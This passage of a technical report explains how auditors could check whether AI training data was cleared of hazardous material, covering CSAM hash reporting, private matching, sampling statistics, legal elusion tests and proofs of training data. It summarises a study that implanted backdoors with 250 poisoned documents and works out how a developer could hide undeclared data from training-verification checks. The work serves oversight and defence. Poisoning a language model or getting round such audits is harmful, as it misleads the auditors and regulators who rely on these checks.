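Companies use the "Generative AI" checkbox on NCMEC's reporting form differently. Some tick it for an image made by AI, others for a user's attempt to generate one, and Amazon ticked it for known images in training data. Amazon sent 78 percent of the 485,000 AI-related reports that NCMEC received in one six-month period, and Amazon says none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The checkbox led to a misunderstanding in July 2025, when the New York Times reported the total under a headline that described AI-generated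 abuse images as flooding the internet.

The mistake lasted about six months, until Bloomberg investigated in January 2026. By then the supposed surge had appeared in a press release for a US Senate bill on keeping CSAM out of AI models. Pfefferkorn blames both organisations. Amazon could have explained its reports in a few sentences, and NCMEC had known since at least early 2025 that companies used the checkbox in different ways.

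NCMEC could not verify the matches because Amazon had provided neither the files nor their hashes. An analyst could have looked at the image if Amazon had provided the file. If it had provided a perceptual hash and the list entry it matched, NCMEC could have recomputed the distance between the two to see whether they were nearly identical or only vaguely similar. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the high false-positive rate only about a week before their exchange.

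Amazon's loose threshold was reasonable for cleaning data, because losing a harmless picture does a developer almost no harm. It was much less suitable for reports to NCMEC, which tries to identify victims. Amazon could have removed everything that matched at the loose threshold and reported only the closer matches, or at least included the distance with each report. NCMEC's form also made this harder, because it had no dedicated field for a perceptual hash or a PhotoDNA match.

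Better reports would still not have confirmed that the training data was clean. NCMEC would also have needed to know how many images Amazon had scanned, which lists it had used and which data sources it had left out. Even with the files themselves, NCMEC could have checked only whether Amazon's matches were correct, not whether the scan had missed other abuse images.

### New and AI-generated images

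Newly made abuse images stay off the lists until someone finds and confirms them, and AI generators can produce new ones faster than analysts can review them. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These figures cover only the images the IWF found, so the total is presumably much larger.

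Classifiers can flag images that are not on any list, but the law makes them hard to build. Developers have therefore often had to combine separate, lawfully trained models for traits such as age and sexual activity instead of training on abuse images. An exception is the classifier that OpenAI (2026) described in its model card of 16 November, which NCMEC helped train and test on images from past cases under controlled access.

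OpenAI tested the classifier on images its users had uploaded. The company estimated that the new tool would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing one while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would therefore be about 1.9 times as likely to be correct. At fal, an early tester, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the tool's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. The classifier also gives a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated.

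The model card also reports how well the classifier works for different groups of children. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the classifier caught about 61.3 percent of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. A developer that reported only the average recall would hide this difference, and the abuse images left in its training data would disproportionately show Black children. Rodriguez and colleagues expect other classifiers to have similar biases.

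OpenAI's precision figures also come from user uploads and flagged cases. Abuse images are probably more common there than in a general web crawl, so the classifier's precision on training data would probably be much lower. A developer could delete everything the classifier flagged, but an auditor who wanted to know how many of those images were abusive would need reviewers legally allowed to look at a sample. OpenAI offers the tool free to approved organisations, and ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that these organisations must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Many independent researchers could not meet that condition.

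### Matching without showing the list or the data

A developer does not want to hand its training data to NCMEC, and NCMEC does not want every developer to have its list. A cryptographic method called private set intersection lets two parties find the items they have in common without revealing the rest.

In one common version, each side turns its hashes into numbers and picks a secret number. It raises each hash to the power of its secret number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. The sides then exchange the results and repeat the step on each other's values. The result is the same whichever secret number is applied first, so an image that both sides have ends up as the same number.

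A toy example uses the prime 23. Suppose that both sides have an image whose hash is 4, and that the developer's secret is 3 and NCMEC's is 5:

- The developer computes 4³ = 64, which leaves 18. NCMEC raises 18 to the power of 5, which leaves 3.
- NCMEC computes 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12. The developer raises 12 to the power of 3, which also leaves 3.

The results match, so the image is on the list. Another of the developer's images, with a hash of 9, would produce 6 and match nothing. Real systems use numbers so large that neither side can work backwards to the other's hashes.

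If NCMEC shuffles the developer's values before returning them, the developer learns only how many images match. That count might be enough for an auditor, but a developer would need to know which images matched to remove them.

This takes little computing. If a processor core can do about 20,000 of these operations a second, 5 billion images would take the two sides roughly 140 core-hours in total. At 32 bytes per image, the developer would send about 160 gigabytes.

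Perceptual hashes are harder to match privately because this kind of scrambling does not preserve the distance between them. Two hashes that differ in a single bit become unrelated numbers, so matching scrambled hashes would miss resized and recompressed copies. Cryptographers have designed protocols that compare distances on encrypted data, but these need more computing and communication.

Private matching also hides mistakes and omissions. NCMEC could not tell whether the developer had entered its whole dataset or had left out the sources most likely to contain abuse images. A published commitment to the dataset would help prevent such omissions. As with the harmless sentences in a text search, the auditor could also ask the developer to add test images at the start of its image pipeline and NCMEC to add their hashes to the list. The developer should not know which images are the tests.

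### Checking a secret list

Outsiders also have reason to ask what is on the list. Apple announced a private matching system for photos stored in iCloud in 2021 and dropped the plan the following year. Critics had feared, among other things, that a government could have political or other lawful images added to the list unnoticed.

The cryptographers Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer have since proposed ways for the public to check such a list without seeing it. Under one proposal, outside groups certify that they approve the list in use. If child-protection organisations in several countries did this, no single government or organisation could secretly add an entry.

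Another of their methods proves that a particular lawful image is not on the list. A simple way is to sort the list, publish a commitment to it, and then reveal the two neighbouring entries that the image's hash would fall between, which shows that the hash is absent. That would expose two real entries, so a practical scheme has to disguise the hashes first.

These proposals mainly address the fear that a list contains too much. Someone checking a removal claim has more reason to worry that the developer used an outdated or partial list. To address this, NCMEC and the other organisations could publish a dated cryptographic commitment to each version of their lists, along with the number of entries. The developer would then have to identify in its scan records which version it used. Cryptography cannot establish that the listed images show abuse, so people who may lawfully view them still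 have to audit a sample.

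## Estimating by sampling what a filter left behind

Searches and hash lists find only what somebody thought to look for. A random sample can turn up hazardous documents that nobody anticipated, because every document in the filtered corpus is equally likely to be selected. It also lets an auditor estimate how much hazardous content the filter missed, with a stated margin of error. Developers don't publish such estimates.

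### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor reads n documents drawn at random and finds nothing hazardous. If a share p of the corpus is hazardous, each draw has a probability of 1 − p of being harmless, and the probability that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 percent confidence, the auditor can rule out any p that would make this probability lower than 5 percent. The limit is the p for which

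(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit on prevalence is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Finding no hazardous documents in a sample of 3,000 puts their prevalence below 1 in 1,000, but a corpus of a billion documents could still contain up to a million of them.

Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones. Each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of finding one, so the auditor needs about 3 million draws for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At a minute per document, that is 50,000 hours of reading, or 25 years of full-time work for one person. A single hit would show only that some hazardous documents remain. To estimate how many remain to within about 20 percent, the auditor would need around 100 hits, and so about 100 million draws.

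### Sampling where hazardous documents are most likely

An auditor can do much better by dividing the corpus into groups, called strata, and sampling each one separately. The auditor might score every document with a classifier, preferably one unrelated to the developer's filter, and put the million highest-scoring documents in a stratum of their own. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 hazardous documents land there:

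| Where the auditor samples | Documents | Hazardous documents | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 1 billion | 1,000 | 3 million |
| Top-scoring million | 1 million | 900 | 3,300 |
| Everything else | 999 million | 100 | 30 million |

Reading 3,300 documents takes about 55 hours, so an auditor can refute a developer's claim to have removed everything with little work. Confirming the claim is much harder. If all 3,300 documents sampled from the top million are harmless, the auditor can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the million contains fewer than about 900 hazardous documents. That sample provides no information about the other 999 million, and an equally large clean sample from those would show only that they contain fewer than about 900,000.

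To draw useful conclusions about the whole corpus, the auditor needs separate evidence of how well the classifier ranks documents. If at least 90 percent of all hazardous documents are in the top million, the limit for the corpus is about 1,000. If only half are, it is about 1,800. This method spares the auditor an impossible amount of reading, but it relies on an assumption about the classifier's recall, so it is worth using only if somebody has tested that recall on realistic documents.

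When the sample contains hazardous documents, the auditor can estimate how many are in the whole pool instead of only setting an upper bound. Nine hits in 10,000 draws from the top million would give an estimate of 900 hazardous documents in that million, with a 95 percent range of roughly 410 to 1,710.

### Estimating recall from the removed and the kept documents

The obvious way to estimate a filter's recall is to sample both the documents it removed and the ones it kept. In the invented corpus from the first section, the filter removed about 10.1 million of 10 billion documents. The removed documents included 95,000 hazardous ones, and the filter missed another 5,000.

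An auditor who read 10,000 of the removed documents would find about 94 hazardous ones and could estimate fairly well how many the filter had caught. But a sample of 10,000 kept documents would almost certainly contain no hazardous ones. By the rule of three, the kept pile could still contain up to 3 million hazardous documents, so the filter's recall could be between 3 and 100 percent. To show that recall was at least 90 percent, the auditor would need to sample about 2.8 million kept documents and find none hazardous. Even if the true recall were 95 percent, a sample of that size would contain no hazardous documents only about a quarter of the time.

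A developer that reported "an estimated recall of 100 percent" from the two samples of 10,000 would mislead readers, even though the arithmetic is correct. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) warns that someone who relies on a single estimate may accept a seriously incomplete search as thorough, and recommends calculating a range instead.

### Planted documents

The auditor can avoid the problem of rarity by planting test documents in the raw data before filtering and counting how many the filter removes. If the filter catches 285 out of 300, its recall on such documents is about 95 percent, with a range of roughly 92 to 97. If it catches all 300, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 percent on the miss rate. A few hundred test documents are enough for a corpus of any size.

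The result applies only to documents like the planted ones. Artificial documents may differ too much from real ones to give a reliable result, as Anthropic's researchers found with AI-written training examples. The auditor should therefore plant real texts that are not already in the corpus, in several languages and formats, including scans and program code. The developer must not know which documents were planted until the filter has finished, and must then delete any that survived so that the test does not add hazardous text to the training data. Auditors cannot use this method with abuse images.

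### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch carry marks. An auditor can use this method, capture–recapture, with two detectors. If detector A finds A hazardous documents, detector B finds B, and M documents appear in both sets, the estimated total is

N ≈ A × B / M

The documents B finds serve as a test set for A. If A finds 800 hazardous documents and B finds 600, and 480 of these are the same, then A has found 80 percent of B's documents. A's 800 are therefore probably about 80 percent of the total, which makes the total about 1,000. Together the detectors found 920 different documents, so about 80 remain undiscovered. People have to confirm that the documents are hazardous before the calculation, because false alarms would distort all three counts.

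The formula assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to miss the documents A missed than the ones A found. This is rarely true of text classifiers. If there were another 1,000 hazardous documents in a language that neither detector handles, the three counts and the estimate would stay the same, although the true total would be 2,000. When detectors tend to miss the same documents, the estimate of the residue is too low. An auditor should therefore pair methods that work differently, such as a term list and a search by meaning, and treat the result as a probable minimum.

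Using more detectors helps somewhat. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related formula to a committee of classifiers searching for relevant documents. The estimates fluctuated drastically at first and became steadier once several classifiers had found the same documents. The documents that a developer's filter caught are no longer in the kept data, so an auditor checking a removal claim would have to run the second detector on the unfiltered data or compare the documents it flags with the developer's removal log.

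### How lawyers check for missed documents

Lawyers in US civil litigation have worked on a similar problem for years. Each side has to search its own files and hand over what is relevant, and its opponent can't see what the search missed. Many lawyers use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software learns from reviewers' decisions and ranks the remaining documents by likely relevance, and nobody reads the lowest-ranked ones. They often check the result with an elusion test, reading a random sample of the unread documents to estimate what share is relevant.

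Courts accept the general approach. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* (2018) describes a ruling that applied the elusion test to an ordinary keyword search. In a 2023 patent case that the law firm Sidley summarised, a court-appointed special master found a company's first elusion testing clearly inadequate and ordered the company to hand over documents that elusion testing had turned up.

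The main dispute is over whether an elusion test is enough. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for an association of e-discovery specialists, works through an invented case with 5 million documents:

| Pile | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
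| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

An elusion test samples only the last pile and assumes the reviewers' decisions are correct, which gives a recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76 percent. Sampling all three piles gives a recall of 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37 percent, because it also counts the 300,000 relevant documents that reviewers wrongly rejected.

The three sample sizes come from a 2018 court order in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust case. eDiscovery Today's *Validation Protocol in In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2025) describes the order as a frequently cited model. Courts have since required the same procedure in litigation against Uber and over insulin prices, rejecting proposals to rely on elusion alone. In the insulin case, the judge was reluctant to impose a method on the party doing the search, and eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute*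 (2025) reports that she also declined to decide in advance when the search could stop.

Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, has advised plaintiffs in both cases, and plaintiffs usually benefit from stricter checks. But studies of real documents have also found elusion tests giving higher recall estimates than fuller checks. In one instance from a 2024 comparison that ACEDS cites, the estimate was 94 percent with elusion testing and 65 percent with fuller sampling. In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave reported a review in which the elusion test gave 100 percent and an expert's blind check of the whole collection gave 64 percent.

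In a two-stage filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, a term list flags documents and a classifier then clears some of them. Hazardous documents are probably much more common among these cleared documents than in the rest of the kept data, and *Deep Ignorance* added extra copies of cleared documents to its training mix. An auditor should therefore sample the cleared documents as a separate stratum.

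Lawyers' sample sizes transfer less well. About 12 percent of the documents in Forrest's example are relevant, so a sample of 2,000 is informative. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation on the number 2399" in the field, because a sample of that size estimates a percentage to within 2 percentage points. In a corpus of a billion documents, 2 percentage points is 20 million documents. Even if a sample of 2,399 contained no hazardous documents, the corpus could still contain 1.25 million. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that people who quote such margins would do better to state the number of documents they sampled, and calls the phrase "statistically significant sample" a non sequitur. Following this advice would improve a developer's report on its filter.

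Litigation doesn't provide a pass mark either. Grossman and Cormack, who helped establish TAR, note that courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have approved its use, but that people still dispute what counts as a reasonable process.

### Mistakes and disagreements among reviewers

All these calculations assume that reviewers label every document correctly. When hazardous documents are very rare, even careful reviewers flag more harmless documents than hazardous ones. Suppose a team reads 3 million documents from the corpus where one document in a million is hazardous, and wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand. It will flag about 3,000 harmless documents and 3 hazardous ones. Specialists can correct this by checking every document the team flagged.

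Missed documents are harder to correct, because nobody looks at them again. If reviewers overlook a fifth of the hazardous documents they read, the limit from a clean sample rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. The auditor can measure the miss rate by mixing known hazardous documents into the sample, which also keeps reviewers alert. According to ACEDS, one cause of error is bias among reviewers who know that every document they are reading has already been judged irrelevant.

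An AI reviewer could read millions of documents, and may be more accurate than a hired team. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes the Redgrave study, in which two reviews covered the same 45,004 documents from an archive on opioids. The generative AI tool found 88 percent of the relevant documents, while a 24-person team using older software found 64 percent. But an AI reviewer probably misses the same kinds of document every time, and the developer's classifier may have missed those kinds too. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) finds no legal authority that declares it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are relevant.

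Careful specialists may also disagree about a document, because the definition of hazardous biology is imprecise. At least two should label each candidate without seeing each other's answers, and the auditor should report the estimate under both the stricter and the broader reading. If both specialists mark the same 6 documents in a sample of 10,000 from the top million, and one of them marks another 6, the estimated number of hazardous documents left in that million is about 600 under the stricter reading and about 1,200 under the broader one.

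### Who draws the random numbers, and when

As with search queries, a developer that knew in advance which 3,300 documents the auditor would read could clean only those. The order of events therefore matters as much as the size of the sample:

1. The developer fixes the numbered list of documents and publishes a commitment to it. The two sides also agree on the strata, the sample sizes and the definition of a hit.
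2. Only then do they draw a random number, in a way that neither can control. Each side could publish the hash of a secret number, after which both reveal their numbers and add them together. They could also use a public source, such as a later lottery draw.
3. Public software turns the result into a list of document positions, so that anyone can repeat the selection.
4. The developer produces exactly those documents. The auditor counts any that it can't produce as hazardous, or at least reports how many are missing.

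Neither side may draw a new sample because it dislikes the result. If a corpus contains enough hazardous content for a single sample to reveal it 95 percent of the time, a developer that drew 20 samples and reported only the best would still have a 64 percent chance of showing a clean one.

The list should describe the training mix, not just the pool of documents it was drawn from. If the developer repeated a document seven times in training, that document should appear seven times on the list.

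### How much residue matters

The best-known result on small amounts of bad data comes from research on deliberate sabotage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to their training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers were trying to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone uses the trigger. Adding 100 documents did not work, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

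This is good evidence that a few bad documents can affect a model even among a huge quantity of clean data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) infers from it that larger models will need increasingly accurate filters.

But 250 is not a threshold for hazardous knowledge. All 250 documents taught one simple association, and nothing in the clean data contradicted it, because the trigger appeared nowhere else. Making a weapon requires many facts and the judgement to combine them, and 250 leftover documents might repeat the same few facts or contain none that matter. The number needed could also be lower than 250, because a model that has already learned a lot of lawful biology may lack only a few details. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

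Studies of ordinary facts suggest that models usually need many examples to learn a fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each trivia question. A 176-billion-parameter model correctly answered 25 percent of questions with about 10 such documents and over 55 percent of those with about 10,000. The researchers also retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents but hardly changed on those with few, which the original model had rarely answered correctly.

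A model may even learn almost nothing from material that makes up too small a share of its training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text. When biographies made up 20 percent of the data, a model with 70 million parameters remembered almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Above 30 percent, its accuracy began to climb. The model's limited capacity went to learning the web text because that reduced its overall error more.

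That is less reassuring for larger models, which reach this point at lower shares. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, added new tasks to the training data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and found that only the larger ones learned the rare and complex tasks. Leftover content that was harmless in one model could therefore matter in a larger successor. Gu and colleagues also found that models remembered more biographies when trained on only a random subset, with each one shown more often. So a few leftover documents that a developer repeats many times might teach a model more than a larger number it sees once.

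Experiments that vary the residue directly are few and use harmless substitutes:

- Shilov and colleagues tried to keep Spanish out of a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Filtering became much less effective when even 1 percent of the Spanish text slipped through, though that was still roughly 7 million tokens.
- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removed medical text and then deliberately added errors to the filter's labels. A small increase in errors weakened the filter considerably when it had been accurate, and made less difference when it was already poor.
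- *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted text favouring one of two named entities. In its smallest model, this raised the preference for that entity by 18.6 percentage points when the planted text was 0.1 percent of tokens, and by 3 points when it was 0.001 percent. Cutting the planted text by 99 percent therefore removed only about 84 percent of its effect.

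These experiments also cast doubt on whether an auditor should count documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that an early OpenAI model, GPT-2, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. In the paper's own experiment, removing whole medical documents left its largest model about as capable in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing. Removing individual medical tokens instead lowered that fraction to less than one seven-thousandth. Much of the useful medical text left behind was apparently in documents that a document filter would classify as harmless.

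For image generators, Friedrich and colleagues found that the share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. When they trained one model for twice as long with the share held at 0.6 percent, its unsafe outputs barely changed, from 18.4 to 18.8 percent. A backdoor may depend on the count because it is a single distinctive pattern, whereas a general tendency to generate unsafe scenes reflects the balance of the whole dataset. Hazardous knowledge probably falls between the two.

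For an open model, the difference between 100 and 1,000 leftover documents may be small compared with what a determined user could add later. *DETER* (2026) trained models with up to about a billion parameters on data without medical text. Fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, perhaps a few dozen documents, made the largest filtered model as good as an unfiltered one at predicting such text. However, predicting text is a much weaker test than answering hard questions, and the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted far more training.

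No published experiment measures how a real weapons-related or hacking capability changes with the amount of residue, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists the quantity and quality of data that a dangerous capability requires as an open question. Until it is answered, an auditor should report the residue as a count, as a share of training tokens and by how serious the documents are. An auditor who still wanted to show that a billion documents contained fewer than 250 hazardous ones would need to draw 12 million at random from the whole corpus and find none hazardous. If there were good evidence that a classifier ranked nearly all hazardous documents in its top million, drawing about 12,000 from that million and finding none hazardous would be enough.

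## Proving that the inspected data is the data the model was trained on

Searching and sampling a corpus does not show that the model was trained on it. A developer could present a clean dataset for inspection and train on a different one, or train on the clean dataset plus a few thousand undeclared documents. A trained model consists of numbers, with no readable record of its training text, so the auditor needs other evidence linking it to the inspected data.

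Researchers use the term "proof of training data" for a procedure that provides evidence that the inspected data is the data the model was trained on. Existing procedures can detect that a developer swapped a large part of its data, but nobody has yet shown one that would reliably detect a small hazardous addition to the training data of a large commercial model.

### Fixing a dataset with one short number

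A developer can commit to a dataset by publishing a hash of it. Anyone who later receives the dataset can hash it again to check whether it has changed. But with a single hash for the whole dataset, an auditor would need all of the data to check one document. To avoid this, the developer can build a Merkle tree by hashing each document separately, then combining the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains.

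Take four documents, A to D, whose hashes are 5, 8, 2 and 7. To keep the numbers small, suppose the rule for combining two hashes is to multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by 101:

| Part of the tree | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 × 5 + 7 × 8 = 71 | 71 |
| C and D | 3 × 2 + 7 × 7 = 55 | 55 |
| Root | 3 × 71 + 7 × 55 = 598 | 93 |

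The developer publishes only the root, 93. If the auditor later asks for document C, the developer hands it over with two numbers: 7, the hash of D, and 71, the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, gets 2, and works up the tree to 55 and then 93. If the developer had replaced C with a document whose hash is 4, the same calculation would give 61 and then 34, which doesn't match. The auditor has checked C without seeing A, B or D.

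With this toy rule, anyone could find other numbers that lead to 93. Real trees use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find such matches. The evidence for one document is also short. It takes 2 extra hashes in a tree of four documents and 34, or about a kilobyte, in a tree of 10 billion.

A developer's commitment to a dataset is much stronger evidence if it is made before training than if it is made afterwards. Once training is over, the developer can commit to whatever dataset it would like the auditor to see. If it commits beforehand, the auditor can require the training run to depend on the commitment, which makes it much harder to construct a false account later.

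An early commitment proves only that the dataset existed when the commitment was made. The developer could publish the root of a clean corpus and then train on another. It could also publish the roots of several datasets and later point to whichever suits it, so the auditor should register only one commitment for each training run.

### The training transcript

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the idea of a proof of training data. Under this proposal, the developer gives the auditor a training transcript, which contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training). In principle, the auditor could repeat the whole run and compare the results. But a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers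 combined, so the researchers looked for checks that need less.

One check concerns how training begins. A developer normally uses a random number, the seed, to set the model's starting weights and shuffle the data. (Weights are another name for a model's parameters.) Choi and colleagues instead compute the seed from the data:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r )

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is a number the developer may pick so that it can run several experiments on the same data.

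Under this rule, changing one character of one document changes the starting weights and the order of all the data. This blocks two ways of faking a transcript. A developer that had trained on hazardous data could otherwise claim to have started from weights that were already close to the finished model, or craft harmless-looking documents that push the weights towards it.

The second check uses the fact that a model briefly predicts a document unusually well just after training on it. The researchers measure this with the loss, a number that is higher when the model predicts a text badly. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

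M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

where the held-out documents are ones that the developer set aside and never trained on. The auditor then looks at how much M rises between the checkpoint before the document's turn and the checkpoint after it. With invented numbers:

| | Checkpoint before | Checkpoint after |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on held-out documents | 3.20 | 3.18 |
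| Loss on d | 3.21 | 3.08 |
| Memorisation, M | −0.01 | 0.10 |

The model improved slightly on everything but much more on d, so M rose by 0.11. A single document is weak evidence because the numbers are noisy, but an average over many documents shows whether a checkpoint came from training on the data the developer listed for it.

The third check is to re-run part of the training. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains on the listed data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The same calculation can come out slightly differently on different hardware, so the auditor has to allow a margin of difference between the two checkpoints.

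Choi and colleagues tested these checks mainly on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text in 18,000 steps, each of which adjusted the weights once using a batch of 491,520 tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments.

For the first two checks, the auditor needs 1.3 percent as much computing as training used. The auditor samples 1 percent of the documents and does the equivalent of four loss calculations for each. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as training on the document, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or 1.3 percent. Re-running any one of the 18 segments would add 5.6 percent.

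The checks detected some crude fakes. When the researchers joined the first half of one training run to the second half of another, the weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the earlier data. Adding made-up checkpoints to smooth the change also failed, because those checkpoints showed no memorisation of the data listed for them.

Undeclared additions were much harder to catch. The memorisation test can't find them, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code equal to 5 percent of a segment, about 25 million tokens. The weights moved further than usual in that segment, and re-running it confirmed that something was wrong. The researchers admit that a developer could escape detection by adding a modest amount of data in only a few segments. A developer could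 also leave out some declared data to keep the size of the weight change normal, though the researchers' tests could distinguish a segment missing 5 percent of its data from an intact one.

This weakness is a serious problem for anyone checking a removal claim, because an extra 25 million tokens could hold 25,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, far more than a developer would need to add to break its promise.

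### Recording every step

*Training Witnesses* tries to close this gap by checking the run while it happens. A separate program on the developer's machines, the prover, goes through the same routine at every step:

1. Before the step, it records fingerprints of the weights, of the batch of data, and of the optimiser state, which is the set of running averages that the training software uses to decide how far to move each weight.
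2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimiser state.
3. It computes a random-looking number from the record itself and uses this to decide whether to replay the step. In the tests, it replayed 1 percent of steps.
4. If it replays the step, it runs the declared training program again on the declared batch and compares the results.
5. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous one, so that nobody can later remove or rewrite a step.

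The order matters, because the developer has to commit to the result of a step before anyone knows whether the prover will replay it.

Fully hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the prover computes a much smaller summary, called a sketch. Suppose a row of the model has two weights, 2 and 1, and the sketch multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.8 and adds the results, which gives 2.0. Changing either weight alone changes the sketch, so to keep it at 2.0, a cheating developer has to change both, for example to 6 and −2. In general, if the sketch of a row has l numbers, the developer has to change at least l + 1 weights in that row to keep the sketch the same, which leaves more altered weights for the random checks to find.

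A developer could also try to hide data in the training program instead of the batches. The prover therefore seals a copy of the program at the start and measures its size, since a large hidden dataset would make the program conspicuously big.

An auditor can query the finished certificate to check that the developer trained on a given text (an inclusion query) or did not (an exclusion query). To allow this, the prover stores a hash of every window of L consecutive tokens in each batch, where L is fixed in advance.

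The researchers tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, which they split across two processors, the system increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. They measured this over 100 million tokens of training, a tiny fraction of a commercial run. Commercial developers also use thousands of processors at once, so their overhead might be quite different.

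### How many undeclared steps would escape

If the prover replays 1 percent of steps, each undeclared step has a 99 percent chance of escaping. The chance of catching at least one of k undeclared steps is therefore

1 − 0.99ᵏ

| Undeclared steps | Chance of detection, replaying 1% | Chance of detection, replaying 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

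The formula assumes that replaying an undeclared step always exposes it. This is a fair assumption for ordinary training, because such training changes the optimiser state as well as the weights, and the replay compares that state in full. The researchers prove a weaker guarantee against a developer that edits only the weights, in a way designed to leave the sketch unchanged.

The chance of detection depends on how many training steps contain hazardous data, which a cheating developer can control. Suppose the developer wants to add 5,000 hazardous documents of 1,000 tokens each. If it puts each document in a different batch, it will almost certainly be caught. But the documents total 5 million tokens, enough to fill only about 10 batches of the size used for GPT-2. Packed into those batches, they would have a 90 percent chance of escaping detection. With larger batches, they might fit into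 a single step and have a 99 percent chance of escaping.

*Training Witnesses* reports near-certain detection of any addition large enough to poison a model, but its tests used additions spread evenly through training. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to implant a backdoor would have a 92 percent chance of being detected if they were spread over 250 steps, but a 1 percent chance if they were all used in a single step.

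Packing the documents into 10 batches would probably make the model less likely to learn them, because models usually need to see a fact many times before they learn it. A developer that repeated those batches 30 times would be back at 300 undeclared steps and a 95 percent chance of detection. The method may therefore work better against additions that teach the model something than against additions in general, but nobody has tested this with hazardous knowledge. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting an addition of only 10 steps, an auditor would need the prover to replay about 26 percent of the run.

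The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the developer's conduct and machines. The prover runs on hardware that the developer controls. The fast version protects the prover mainly by scrambling its code, and the researchers assume that the developer can't extract the prover's secret keys or alter it. They tested this assumption by giving an AI agent eight hours to forge a certificate. The agent failed, but the researchers did not commission a professional security audit. They also call their protection of the surrounding Python software "best-effort".

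Another assumption is that each run gets one attempt and that an abandoned run counts as a failure. Otherwise a developer could keep restarting until the random replays happened to miss its undeclared steps. Large training runs often crash for innocent reasons, so a practical scheme would need rules for resuming them that don't reopen this loophole.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Developers would more readily accept all of these methods if the auditor never saw the data. A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets anyone check that a stated calculation gave a stated result, without revealing the private inputs. Roughly, the prover writes the calculation as a list of equations between whole numbers, commits to every intermediate value, and answers random challenges that would almost certainly expose a false value.

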